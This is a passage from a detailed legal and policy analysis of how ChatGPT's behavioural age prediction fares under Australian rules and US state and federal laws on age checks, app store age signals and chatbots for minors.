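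The second option seems to comply with the codes if the estimate is accurate enough, which shows that the Australian rules allow more use of inference than Ofcom does. But a system that missed 12% of minors would give explicit material to 120 of every 1,000 minors who asked for it. That would not exceed any limit eSafety has set, but OpenAI would still have to defend that error rate for material in the highest risk tier, when it could have run a stronger check at the time of the request.

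Age inference would be easier to defend if OpenAI required a selfie or document check from anyone whose estimate was missing or doubtful. It currently offers that check only to adults who want to leave the teen version. Some of those adults can't use it, which fits poorly with eSafety's expectations on appeals.

OpenAI also doesn't run age prediction on verified accounts, so it could miss a child who uses an adult's login. The ways children get round checks, according to eSafety, include relying on another person's verified age and using second-hand devices that still hold an adult's login. OpenAI could reduce this risk by continuing to check verified accounts for signs that someone else is using them, but it would then have to keep monitoring adults who verified their age to avoid being monitored.

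## Judging it under US state laws on websites, social media and app stores

American states have passed laws that call for age checks on pornography websites, social media and app stores. Only the app store laws clearly cover ChatGPT, and they mainly require OpenAI to act on an age that someone else supplied. The social media laws are still useful for judging age prediction, because New York's rules set numerical limits on how many minors a check may miss. States have also written separate laws for chatbots.

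| Law | What it covers | Test for the age check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 1181 | Websites with more than one-third sexual material | Identity document or transaction records | In force |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act rules | Social media with personalised feeds | Maximum share of minors missed at each age | Take effect 25 January 2027 |
| Utah Minor Protection in Social Media Act | Social media | 95% accuracy | Blocked since 2024 |
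| Texas HB 18 | Social media and similar services | Stated age, which parents can dispute | Courts still deciding on a partial block |
| Texas SB 2420 | App stores and mobile apps | "Commercially reasonable" check by the app store | In force during an appeal |
| California AB 1043 | Operating systems, app stores and apps | Age entered when someone sets up a device | Starts in January 2027 |
| Utah App Store Accountability Act | App stores and mobile apps | Commercially available methods designed to be accurate | Duties start 6 May 2027 |

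### Pornography websites

Texas's HB 1181, passed in 2023, applies to commercial websites on which more than one-third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. The law defines that phrase by adapting the usual legal test for obscenity.

These websites must use "reasonable age verification methods", in the words quoted by Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). But the law doesn't leave companies to decide what is reasonable. It lists the options:

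- digital identification
- government-issued identification
- a commercially reasonable method that relies on "public or private transactional data"

Transactional data means records of a person's dealings with an organisation, and the law gives mortgage, education and employment records as examples. Behavioural inference doesn't fit this list well. OpenAI could argue that a chat is also a customer's dealing with a company, but the data has to verify the customer's age, and a question about algebra doesn't do that. An identity document, one of the fallback checks, would qualify, but a selfie probably wouldn't, because the list doesn't mention estimating age from a face.

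ChatGPT almost certainly falls below the one-third threshold, because it restricts explicit sexual content for users of all ages. The shelved adult mode would probably not have changed this. Even if 5% of replies had been erotic, the share would have been far below a third. It isn't obvious how to count a chatbot's material, since it writes most of it on request for one person, but by any sensible count, erotica would have had to make up a large part of ChatGPT's use to reach the threshold.

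HB 1181 would therefore not have required an age check if OpenAI had offered erotica inside ordinary ChatGPT, but it probably would have if OpenAI had put the same feature on a separate website. A chatbot built mainly for sexual role play could also cross the threshold. A state could cover general chatbots too by lowering or dropping the threshold.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including its power to restrict what adults read and watch. Courts review some restrictions more strictly than others. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

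The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association, challenged HB 1181. The district court applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the age check. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the age check but rejected a requirement to display health warnings. On 27 June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the age check in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The Court wrote that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*.

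The level of scrutiny matters for age inference. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the Supreme Court considered earlier federal laws on sexual material online, age verification did not appear to be the least restrictive way to protect children. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state can insist on documents, and a pornography site can't defeat the law merely by showing that another method, such as inference, would burden adults less.

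The decision does not settle whether a state may require age checks for other kinds of speech. The free-speech group FIRE argues that it should apply only to material that a state may lawfully keep from minors, and points out that the Court limited its holding to cases where the state "seeks only to verify age". Unlike pornography, most of what ChatGPT writes is not material that a state may keep from minors, so a state would need a different justification to require an identity document from anyone who wanted help with chemistry.

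### New York's limits on errors

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act restricts personalised feeds and night-time notifications for users under 18. The state's attorney general released the final rules on 28 July 2026. A platform may show a user a personalised feed only after it has determined that the user is an adult or obtained a parent's consent. It must still offer the service, without that feed, to minors who lack consent.

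New York's SAFE for Kids Act rules cover feeds of material that users create or share, selected using information about the user or their device. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), a platform is covered if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds over any six-month period. Search results, private communications and responses to clear requests for particular media don't count. The rules don't cover ChatGPT in its ordinary form, because its answers come from software rather than other users and respond to a request. They would apply if OpenAI added such a feed and users spent enough of their time on it.

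New York's final rules accept age inference, which ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes as using "verified information other than a direct statement of age". That could include activity on the platform, though OpenAI might have to explain how a user's choice of topics counts as "verified". But the rules also define age estimation to include the analysis of behavioural characteristics, so OpenAI could make a good case that ChatGPT's method fits one category or the other.

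The accuracy requirement is harder to meet. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives New York's limits, which are strictest for young children. The next table compares them with systems A and B, the invented systems from earlier that each miss 12 of 100 minors.

| Age | Maximum share missed | Missed by system A | Missed by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
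| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| 16 | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| 17 | 15% | 30% | 13% |

Both systems fail, because a company can't make up for a failure at one age with good results at another. System A protects the youngest children but misses too many 17-year-olds and slightly too many 14- and 15-year-olds. System B meets the limit only at 17.

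ChatGPT's reported miss rate of 12% is below the limit for 17-year-olds, but it is probably too high as an average for all minors. A system that missed exactly the permitted share at every age would miss 7.3% of the minors in the example, where older teenagers are the largest group. With equal numbers at each age from 13 to 17, it would miss 5.6%. An average of 12% could satisfy the rules only if at least 57% of the minors were 17 and nearly all the others were 16.

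This comparison assumes that the 12% covers minors of all ages and that it leaves out teenagers who gave their real age. If OpenAI measured that figure mainly on 17-year-olds, the software might pass at that age. OpenAI would need results for each age group before it could apply for certification.

### How inference could pass in New York

A platform could make age inference more likely to pass by letting the software return inconclusive results, which the error limits exclude. Suppose the software must class every user as a minor or an adult, and it fails because it classes 30 of 100 17-year-olds as adults. If it instead marks 18 of those 30 as inconclusive and the platform asks them for another check, only 12 count as missed, which is within the limit.

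The rules also have a "total accuracy minimum" that stops companies from relying only on methods that rarely give an answer. In the version proposed in 2025, this minimum applied the same limits to missed minors and inconclusive results combined, and at least one of a platform's methods had to meet it. A platform could therefore use inference first, with a more conclusive method as a backup.

If every method is inconclusive, the platform may presume that the user is an adult, unless it has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. This presumption would probably not apply to a user who has told the platform that she is 13.

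Unlike ChatGPT, platforms in New York must treat new users as minors until an age check succeeds. If an age estimate took two weeks, adults would therefore have no personalised feed during the wait, but children wouldn't be exposed to one.

Face scans don't automatically pass either. In *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, Rescorla and Cooper (2025) cite results from the US standards institute NIST in which even the best algorithms had more than a 25% chance of judging a 17-year-old to be 18 or over, while New York allows 15%. A platform can reduce these errors by requiring an estimated age above 18, but then more young adults fail. They also cite Australian results in which one company's face scan rejected 53% of 18-year-olds and 32% of 20-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over.

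New York doesn't limit how often platforms may mistake adults for minors. A platform could meet the limits on missed minors by treating everyone as a minor, although it would lose much of its audience. The attorney general's office argued in the proposal that companies already have an incentive to let adults through. Rescorla and Cooper replied that each additional method costs money, so a company may prefer to reject adults who are expensive to check. They wanted a cap on the share of users who can't prove their age by any method offered. The final rules require testers to measure how many adults are wrongly restricted, but they don't include that cap.

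The limits also apply to each method separately. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, warns that methods can pass individually and still perform badly together. For example, a 17-year-old who fails one check might be allowed to try another. If each check wrongly passes 15% of 17-year-olds and their errors are independent, about 28% will pass at least one of the two. A second try helps adults whom the first check wrongly rejected, but it also lets more minors through.

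Every method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get round it. Rescorla and Cooper object that this figure depends on which tricks the tester chooses. Suppose a system detects 99% of faked selfies but only half of the teenagers who borrow an adult's account. It passes if one in 100 test attempts involves a borrowed account, but fails if ten do. Under the 2025 proposal, testers would give more weight to the most common tricks, but nobody has good figures on which tricks are most common for behavioural inference.

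An accredited outside company must test and certify each method every year, and platforms must keep the results for at least ten years. Platforms must offer at least one method that doesn't require government ID, and users can appeal. These requirements would reveal much of what OpenAI hasn't published about age prediction, but mainly to the attorney general, because companies don't have to publish the certification reports.

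NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that the rules are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court's decision on pornography doesn't resolve that objection, because the rules restrict feeds of mostly lawful material.

### Other tests for social media

Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act requires measures that can identify whether an account holder is a minor "with an accuracy rate of at least 95%". The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so behavioural inference could qualify.

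However, if accuracy means the share of all accounts sorted correctly, a system that misses more minors can pass the test while one that misses fewer fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, the setting that missed 31 of the 100 minors would pass with 96.0%, while the one that missed 12 would fail with 94.3%. New York avoids this problem by setting separate limits for each age.

No company currently has to meet Utah's standard. NetChoice sued on behalf of companies including Google, Meta and Snapchat, and Deseret News (2026) reports that a court blocked the law in 2024 while the case continues.

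Texas HB 18 depends more on what a company has been told. A company has actual knowledge that a user is under 18 if the user is a "known minor", which includes anyone who registered with an age under 18. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a parent can also establish this knowledge by notifying the company that the child is under 18 or by successfully disputing the registered age.

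None of this requires age inference. HB 18 is aimed at services where users interact and post, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But under HB 18, a parent's notice alone would oblige the company to treat a 16-year-old as a minor, a power ChatGPT doesn't give parents.

In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on HB 18, which requires companies to filter content for minors. The full court has since agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

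California is adding to its rules. *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026) reported a set of new laws in September. The Knight-Georgetown Institute described a bill that would bar social media platforms from offering certain addictive features to users under 16, and said the state's attorney general was still working out key requirements.

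### How an age signal reaches an app

Unlike the other laws, app store laws have the operating system or app store establish a user's age band once and pass it to apps as an age signal. These laws apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI distributes it through app stores, even though it isn't a social network or a pornography site.

California's AB 1043 starts in January 2027. For a 15-year-old with a new tablet, it works like this:

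1. Her mother sets up the tablet, and the operating system asks for the girl's birth date or age.
2. The operating system puts her in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When she downloads and opens the ChatGPT app, the app requests her age signal.
4. The operating system or app store replies that she is 13 to 15, without giving her name or birth date.
5. The law then treats OpenAI as having actual knowledge of her age band.

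The signal can only be as accurate as what the parent enters, and AB 1043 doesn't require proof. In practice this is a form of self-declaration, usually by a parent, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) calls it age verification. It should work well when parents set up their children's devices, and badly when a teenager sets up his own phone and claims to be 30.

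AB 1043 doesn't say what OpenAI must do once it has the signal. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* notes that the law creates no new requirement for parental consent. Its effect comes through other laws, because OpenAI could no longer say it didn't know a user's age. Goodwin's *California's Year-End Privacy Wave* (2025) explains that the knowledge the law gives developers could trigger duties under federal children's privacy law and state laws that apply only to companies with actual knowledge of a user's age.

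Unlike age prediction, the signal also shows whether a user is under 13 or under 16. At the first launch, ChatGPT might identify a ten-year-old who signed up as a 30-year-old, without needing weeks of chats.

Texas SB 2420, the *App Store Accountability Act*, puts more of the work on the app store. When someone in Texas creates an app store account, the store must use a "commercially reasonable method of verification" to check their age band. The bands are the same as California's. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download or purchase. It then gives developers the age band and consent status.

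The phrase "commercially reasonable" doesn't rule out inferring a user's age. An app store could argue that an account opened 20 years ago belongs to an adult, and the law protects stores that consistently and in good faith use "widely adopted industry standards". But OpenAI can't substitute age prediction for the store's information, because a developer must have a system that uses that information to verify each user's age band and parental consent for each minor. The store's information could also help ChatGPT confirm the parental consent that OpenAI requires for teenagers, since OpenAI doesn't describe any check for it.

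OpenAI may use the store's data only to apply age restrictions, comply with the law and set up safety features. It must delete the data once it has verified the age band, so it can't keep store records to train its age prediction model.

Utah's law is similar, but the state amended it before the main duties began. Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026), stores must check age using "commercially available methods that are reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". For a minor, these methods include a parent's statement of age together with other age information from the creation or use of the account. A store can therefore use inference from account use as part of its check, but not in place of the parent's statement.

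In Utah, a developer can request the signal when someone downloads the app or opens a new account, and otherwise normally no more than once a year. It can also ask again if it reasonably suspects that someone outside the verified age band is using the account. Age prediction could give OpenAI grounds for that suspicion, for example if an account with an adult signal suddenly fills with questions about Year 8 homework.

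Under California's AB 1043, an age signal gives the developer actual knowledge of the user's age. The Texas and Utah laws have no such provision, but a developer that has received "13 to 15" would still find it hard to deny knowing. Those two laws also cover only mobile devices, while AB 1043 includes computers. All three laws centre on apps, so a teenager who opens ChatGPT in a browser could avoid the signal. A 2026 California bill, AB 1856, would have extended the system to browsers and websites, but its author dropped that part, according to the digital rights group EFF.

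### When the signal and the software disagree

OpenAI could receive a signal that a user is an adult while its own software classifies her as a minor, or the other way round. California and Utah have different rules for this, and Texas has none.

| Age signal | What OpenAI's own evidence shows | California | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Behaviour suggests a minor | Adult, unless the evidence is clear and convincing | No rule | Minor, if an estimate counts as "age data" |
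| Adult | The user repeatedly says she is 13 | Possibly a minor | No rule | Probably a minor |
| Minor | Behaviour suggests an adult | Minor, unless the evidence is clear and convincing | No rule | Minor |
| Minor | An identity document shows an adult | Probably an adult | No rule | Minor |

In California, the developer must treat the signal as the primary indicator of age unless the developer has "internal clear and convincing information" to the contrary. American courts generally use "clear and convincing" to mean highly probable, so a 60% chance that a user is a minor would not be enough. A score of 95% might be enough, but only if OpenAI could show that 95 of every 100 accounts with that score belong to minors.

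A company can't ignore clear and convincing information, so highly accurate software could oblige it to override a signal that a user is an adult. Weak software would create no such duty, so accuracy testing has a legal purpose. A company that never ran age inference might have less contrary information to deal with, although a child's own statements in a chat could still count.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, argued that AB 1043 effectively stops companies from relying on their own data. It also noted that the law doesn't specify what a company "knows" when its data contradicts the signal. In April 2026 the committee proposed to settle this through AB 1856. If a company had clear and convincing information that a user was in a different age band from the one in the signal, it would have actual knowledge of that band instead.

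OpenAI could probably still give the teen version to a user whose age signal indicates an adult if its own software leaves the user's age in doubt. AB 1043 sets penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, and an adult who loses some features isn't an affected child. The greater risk is giving the adult version to a child because OpenAI relied on its software over a signal that showed the correct age range.

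Under Utah's rule, when a developer first applies its own safety features or default settings, it must use the lowest age band indicated by either the store's data or "age data independently collected by the developer". It is unclear whether an age estimate counts as independently collected data, because OpenAI collects the chats and then infers an age from them. If it does, age prediction can move a user into the teen version but can't override store data showing that the user is a minor.

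An identity document doesn't clearly override the age in an app store's record. Suppose a 19-year-old's app store account wrongly lists him as 17, and he proves his age to Persona with an identity document. In California, OpenAI could probably rely on the document. In Utah, the lowest age band reported for him is still 16 to 17, so he starts with the teen settings until the store corrects its record.

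The Utah rule has limited force. A harmed minor or their parent can sue a developer only over violations the law lists, such as sharing age data or enforcing a contract against a minor without parental consent, and using the wrong age band isn't one of them. But the law protects developers who rely on the store's data in good faith only if they also comply with the law's other requirements, so a company that ignored the lowest-band rule could lose that protection when sued over something else.

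In Texas, OpenAI can avoid liability over its age-verification duty by relying in good faith on the app store's information about a user's age. The law doesn't explain whether good faith allows a company to trust an adult signal from the store when its own software strongly suggests the user is a child. The safest course would be to give that user the teen version and a way to prove they are an adult.

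### Court challenges to the app store laws

Texas's SB 2420 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. A student group and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, challenged it, and in December 2025 a district court blocked it after applying strict scrutiny.

On 4 June 2026, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit let the Texas law take effect while the case continues. Two of the three judges reasoned that an app store listing proposes a commercial transaction, even for a free app, because users give their data in exchange. The law would then face intermediate scrutiny at most, and Texas would need only a "reasonable fit" between its goals and its restrictions. The two judges also thought the law might not regulate speech at all. The third joined only the sentence granting the state's request.

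The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to restore the block, and on 6 July it declined in a one-sentence order. The Court gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence of how it would eventually rule. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the challenge, criticises the result in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026), arguing that treating app stores purely as commercial speech threatens a great deal of protected speech. That argument has some force for ChatGPT, since a parent who refuses consent for the app blocks access to conversations as well as a purchase.

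The CCIA dropped its challenge to Utah's App Store Act on 21 April 2026, after lawmakers delayed the law's main duties. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* (2026) notes that companies may now have to wait until someone sues under the law before they can contest it, because enforcement depends on private claims. A family's lawsuit may therefore be the first case in which a court considers what the law requires of a chatbot.

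## Judging it under US laws on chatbots

State laws on chatbots apply to ChatGPT more directly than the laws on websites, social media and app stores. California has passed two, and a New York bill would require a much tougher age check. They differ mainly in when a company's duties to a child begin.

| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | New York S. 9051-B |
|---|---|---|---|
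| Chatbots covered | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | Nearly all conversational AI |
| Age line | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Age check | None | Device's age signal, or else a reasonable determination | A method allowed by the state's social media rules |
| When duties begin | Once the company knows a user is a minor | Once the company has determined ages, or for all users | Before it offers certain features to anyone |
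| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Main duties on 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Penalty | Private claims of at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional, plus private claims | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Role of age inference | Optional, but may create knowledge | Backup to the signal | Acceptable if it meets the error limits |

### California's first chatbot law

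SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes as AI systems that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they must also be able to meet a user's social needs, and customer service bots are exempt. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but the definition depends on what a system can do, and many people talk to ChatGPT about their feelings. California also reused the definition in a 2026 law named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, so lawmakers evidently thought it covered ChatGPT.

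Some of the duties protect users of all ages. A company must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they could mistake it for a person. New York has had a similar law for AI companions since November 2025. OpenAI can comply with rules like these without estimating anyone's age.

Other duties apply only to a user the company "knows is a minor", according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters (2026). The company must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 243 doesn't require an age check, so the question for OpenAI is whether its own age estimate counts as knowing that a user is a minor.

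### When an estimate becomes knowledge

Suppose a 13-year-old girl registers as a 19-year-old. On the first day, OpenAI has only her false birth date, so it doesn't know that she is a minor.

Some days later, the software gives her account a score, which is the estimated chance that she is a minor. If the score is 40%, OpenAI suspects that she is a minor but doesn't know it. A score of 95% comes closer to knowledge, if tests have shown that such scores are accurate. Her family's lawyer could also point out that if OpenAI then moved her to the teen version and emailed her about it, it must have thought there was a serious chance that she was under 18.

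OpenAI's best reply is that it moves accounts to the teen version as a precaution when it is unsure of the user's age. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, where the software restricts 5% of adults, 88 of the 133 accounts in the teen version (66%) belong to minors. At the setting that restricts only 1% of adults, 88% of the accounts in the teen version belong to minors. A company that restricts fewer adults therefore has better evidence that each account it restricts belongs to a minor, but it misses more minors.

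The argument often won't matter for a child in the teen version, because she already gets most of the protections. It matters more for a child whose score fell just below the threshold, because OpenAI would have given her the adult version despite having a record of, say, a 45% chance that she was a minor.

If the software classifies her as an adult, OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that she is one, and both are wrong. Less accurate software can therefore leave a company with fewer duties. If a company's software misses 12 of every 100 minors instead of 40, it identifies 28 more children, and the company may have duties to them. American courts limit this advantage by generally treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That rule could apply to a company that switched off its software for accounts full of middle-school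 homework, but not to one whose software is merely inaccurate.

Then the girl tells ChatGPT that she is 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, addresses a similar situation in its guidance on children's privacy. If a child mentions her age in a post on a general website and nobody at the company notices, the company may not have actual knowledge of her age. But it may have that knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible employee sees this one, or if someone reports it.

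It's unclear how that guidance applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software analyses the topics of conversations to estimate age, which looks like monitoring, but an employee might never see the girl's message. A single remark would be weak evidence, since she could be joking or writing a story. If she repeated it on several days, mentioned her middle school, and got replies that treated her as 13, OpenAI would find it much harder to deny that it knew. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts stayed in the adult version after statements like these.

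### California's second law makes companies find out

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, but he promised to work on another bill. Lawmakers passed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

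Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company can either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it determines ages, it has to do so in this order:

1. It uses the age signal from the device's operating system or app store.
2. If that doesn't establish the user's age, it relies on a reasonable determination that the user is not a minor, a test borrowed from California's law on addictive social media feeds.

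OpenAI therefore can't use age prediction in place of an available signal, but it may have to override the signal. Newsom signed amendments to the signal law on the same day. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) keeps the proposed rule that "clear and convincing" internal information overrides the signal and gives the company actual knowledge.

The amendments give examples of such information, including what an account holder tells the company about the age of someone using the account. The law defines an account holder as an adult or a minor's parent, so an email from the 13-year-old's mother would qualify more easily than the girl's own statement in a chat. The girl's statement or a well-tested age estimate could still count, because the list isn't complete.

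A teenager also can't get rid of the signal by switching from the app to the website. Once OpenAI has received it, the company's knowledge covers the website too when she logs in from the same device.

Under the amended signal law, a company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong. Neither law protects the company in the same way if its own estimate is wrong, so OpenAI has a reason to rely on the signal whenever it can.

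### California's draft test for users without a signal

Someone who has only opened ChatGPT in a browser may not have a signal. OpenAI would then need to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", in the words of Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. California's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on how to make that determination. The draft rules were still under review after the public comment period, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026).

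Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists "biological or behavioral signals" among the methods the draft regulations accept. Age inference could therefore qualify, but the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* also requires a method to be reasonably effective at identifying people under 18, give consistent results, and be testable, with figures for its accuracy. The draft sets no maximum error rate, so a method that misses 12% of minors would not automatically fail.

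New accounts are a bigger problem. The draft accepts neither a user's own claim to be an adult nor an inconclusive result. If a new ChatGPT account has an adult birth date but no history, OpenAI has no other evidence of the owner's age, so it would have to protect them as a child or ask for another check. New York's social media rules are more lenient about inconclusive results.

A company must also consider everything it knows about a user, including "inferential data" that suggests she may be a minor. If a face scan estimates that the 13-year-old is 19, OpenAI could not reasonably rely on the scan while ignoring her repeated statements about her age or the results of its own software. No single piece of evidence is decisive, but a company that infers users' ages must take the results into account even when it relies on another method.

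The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a non-profit, reads this part of the draft as using inference to disprove that someone is an adult, and suggests also using it to help confirm that someone is. The draft's list of methods already seems to allow this, so the final rules should make that clear.

In another comment, the privacy group EPIC (2026) proposed treating any account more than ten years old as an adult's. This would spare many Facebook users an age check, but no ChatGPT account will be that old until late 2032.

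The draft would require social media companies to publish how well their methods identify minors. SB 1119 adopts the standard for determining age, but it is unclear whether it also adopts the duty to publish. If so, OpenAI would have to release the kind of figure it has so far kept private.

SB 1119 requires a company that allows children to describe publicly how it identifies users who are likely to be children and what it does next. A high-level description of the software would meet this requirement without revealing an error rate. A large company must also have an outside auditor assess its compliance by 1 January 2029, and it must publish a summary of the results.

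### What a mistake costs under Adam's Law

SB 1119 gives children these default settings:

- no memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day

Only a parent can change these settings. A company must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering the child excessively. ChatGPT for Teens already has rules about romance, consciousness and dependence. A two-hour daily limit would be a much bigger change than reminders to take a break.

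The limit would also make mistakes about adults more serious. If OpenAI wrongly treated the 19-year-old student from earlier as a child, she would lose access after two hours a day and couldn't lift the limit herself without showing she was an adult. OpenAI currently lets only some of the adults it restricts verify their age. The draft rules would require an appeals process for adults who are classed as minors or get inconclusive results, but it isn't certain that this requirement, like the duty to publish, applies to chatbots.

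A company can avoid an age check by giving everyone the children's protections, but then it can't change an adult's time and memory settings until it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. An age signal showing that the user is an adult would provide that knowledge. A behavioural estimate might not, so OpenAI would probably still need stronger checks for anyone without a signal.

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over missing default settings, harmful chatbot behaviour and certain other failures. They can't sue over a faulty age check alone. But if OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and he is harmed because he didn't get the protections, the family may be able to sue.

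SB 1119 defines a child as anyone under 18. OpenAI would presumably argue that it determined the boy's age as the law prescribes. That defence should be stronger if OpenAI relied on an incorrect signal than if it relied on software whose error rate it had never disclosed.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors without setting a separate date for the deletion, so those duties should end on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect. The new protections don't start until 1 July, which would leave a six-month gap. The section on determining age also has no separate start date, so companies may have to establish users' ages six months before the main duties to children begin.

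California adopted other laws on children and AI in September 2026. One puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. An age estimate from ChatGPT wouldn't help a toy company comply, because the rule depends on whom the toy is for.

### New York's check before the features

New York's bill would cover almost every chatbot. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the version printed before the Senate's final vote, applies to conversational generative AI that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't answer questions on other topics. ChatGPT answers questions on almost anything, so it would be covered.

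The bill lists features that it considers unsafe for minors. Some are obvious, such as encouraging suicide or producing sexually explicit material. Others are common in ordinary chatbots:

- presenting something as the chatbot's personal opinion
- flattering the user
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- using personal information that the user shared in an earlier session

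A company could offer these features only if it had checked that the user was not a known minor. The check would have to use a method allowed under the state's SAFE for Kids Act rules on social media feeds. Those rules allow behavioural inference, but ChatGPT's reported miss rate is probably too high to pass.

The social media rules take effect more than three weeks after the bill's start date. In the meantime, a company would need a "reasonable" age-check method that guards against circumvention. It could take a user's word about age only when the user claims to be a minor. It would also have to offer at least two methods, including one that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

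The 13-year-old who registered as 19 would therefore start without the restricted features. If an approved check wrongly passed her as an adult, she would get them. If she later told ChatGPT her real age, OpenAI might gain actual knowledge and have to withdraw them. Her statements matter less than under SB 243, because OpenAI would need more than ignorance of her age before it could give her the features.

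The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill set two conflicting standards. One imposed duties to minors only once a company had actual knowledge that a user was a minor, and the other required the company to check every user's age. But the standards serve different purposes, because the required check stops a company from avoiding those duties by never asking users' ages, while the knowledge standard protects a company that used an approved check and got a wrong answer.

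The council's concern about students is harder to answer. It warned that students from lower-income households, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose out if companies withdrew or restricted their tools. OpenAI could reduce the harm by giving everyone a plainer chatbot, without personal opinions or memory, and requiring an age check only for those features. It would still have to ensure that the plainer version never flattered users.

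Under the bill, New York's attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask for unlawfully obtained data, and any algorithm trained on it, to be destroyed. The bill would also require companies to delete information they collect for an age check immediately after the check. It is unclear how this would apply to chats, which OpenAI collects to run ChatGPT but also uses to estimate age.

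### Children under 13

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers personal information from children under 13. A company with a general-audience service needs a parent's verifiable consent once it has actual knowledge that it is collecting such information. COPPA does not require the company to investigate every visitor's age.

Age prediction adds little here, because it doesn't show whether a user is under 13. The girl who says she is 13 is also just too old for COPPA to apply. If she said she was 12, it would again matter whether OpenAI had actual knowledge of her age, this time under federal law. An age signal of "under 13" would be much clearer evidence of that knowledge.

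If OpenAI learns that a user is ten, it needs a parent's consent to collect the child's information, even if the child uses the teen version. It is hard to confirm that the consent really comes from a parent. One parent told the Future of Privacy Forum that children had invented birth dates, used their parents' IDs or entered their own email addresses when a website asked for a parent. The FTC has approved only two new consent methods since 2013.

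An age check may itself collect a child's personal information before a parent has agreed. To help remove this obstacle, the FTC said in a February 2026 policy statement that it would not take action under COPPA against general-audience services that collect information solely to determine age, if they meet conditions on accuracy, security and deletion. A selfie used only for an age check fits this policy well, but months of conversations don't, because OpenAI collects them mainly to provide ChatGPT.

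### Florida's case against OpenAI

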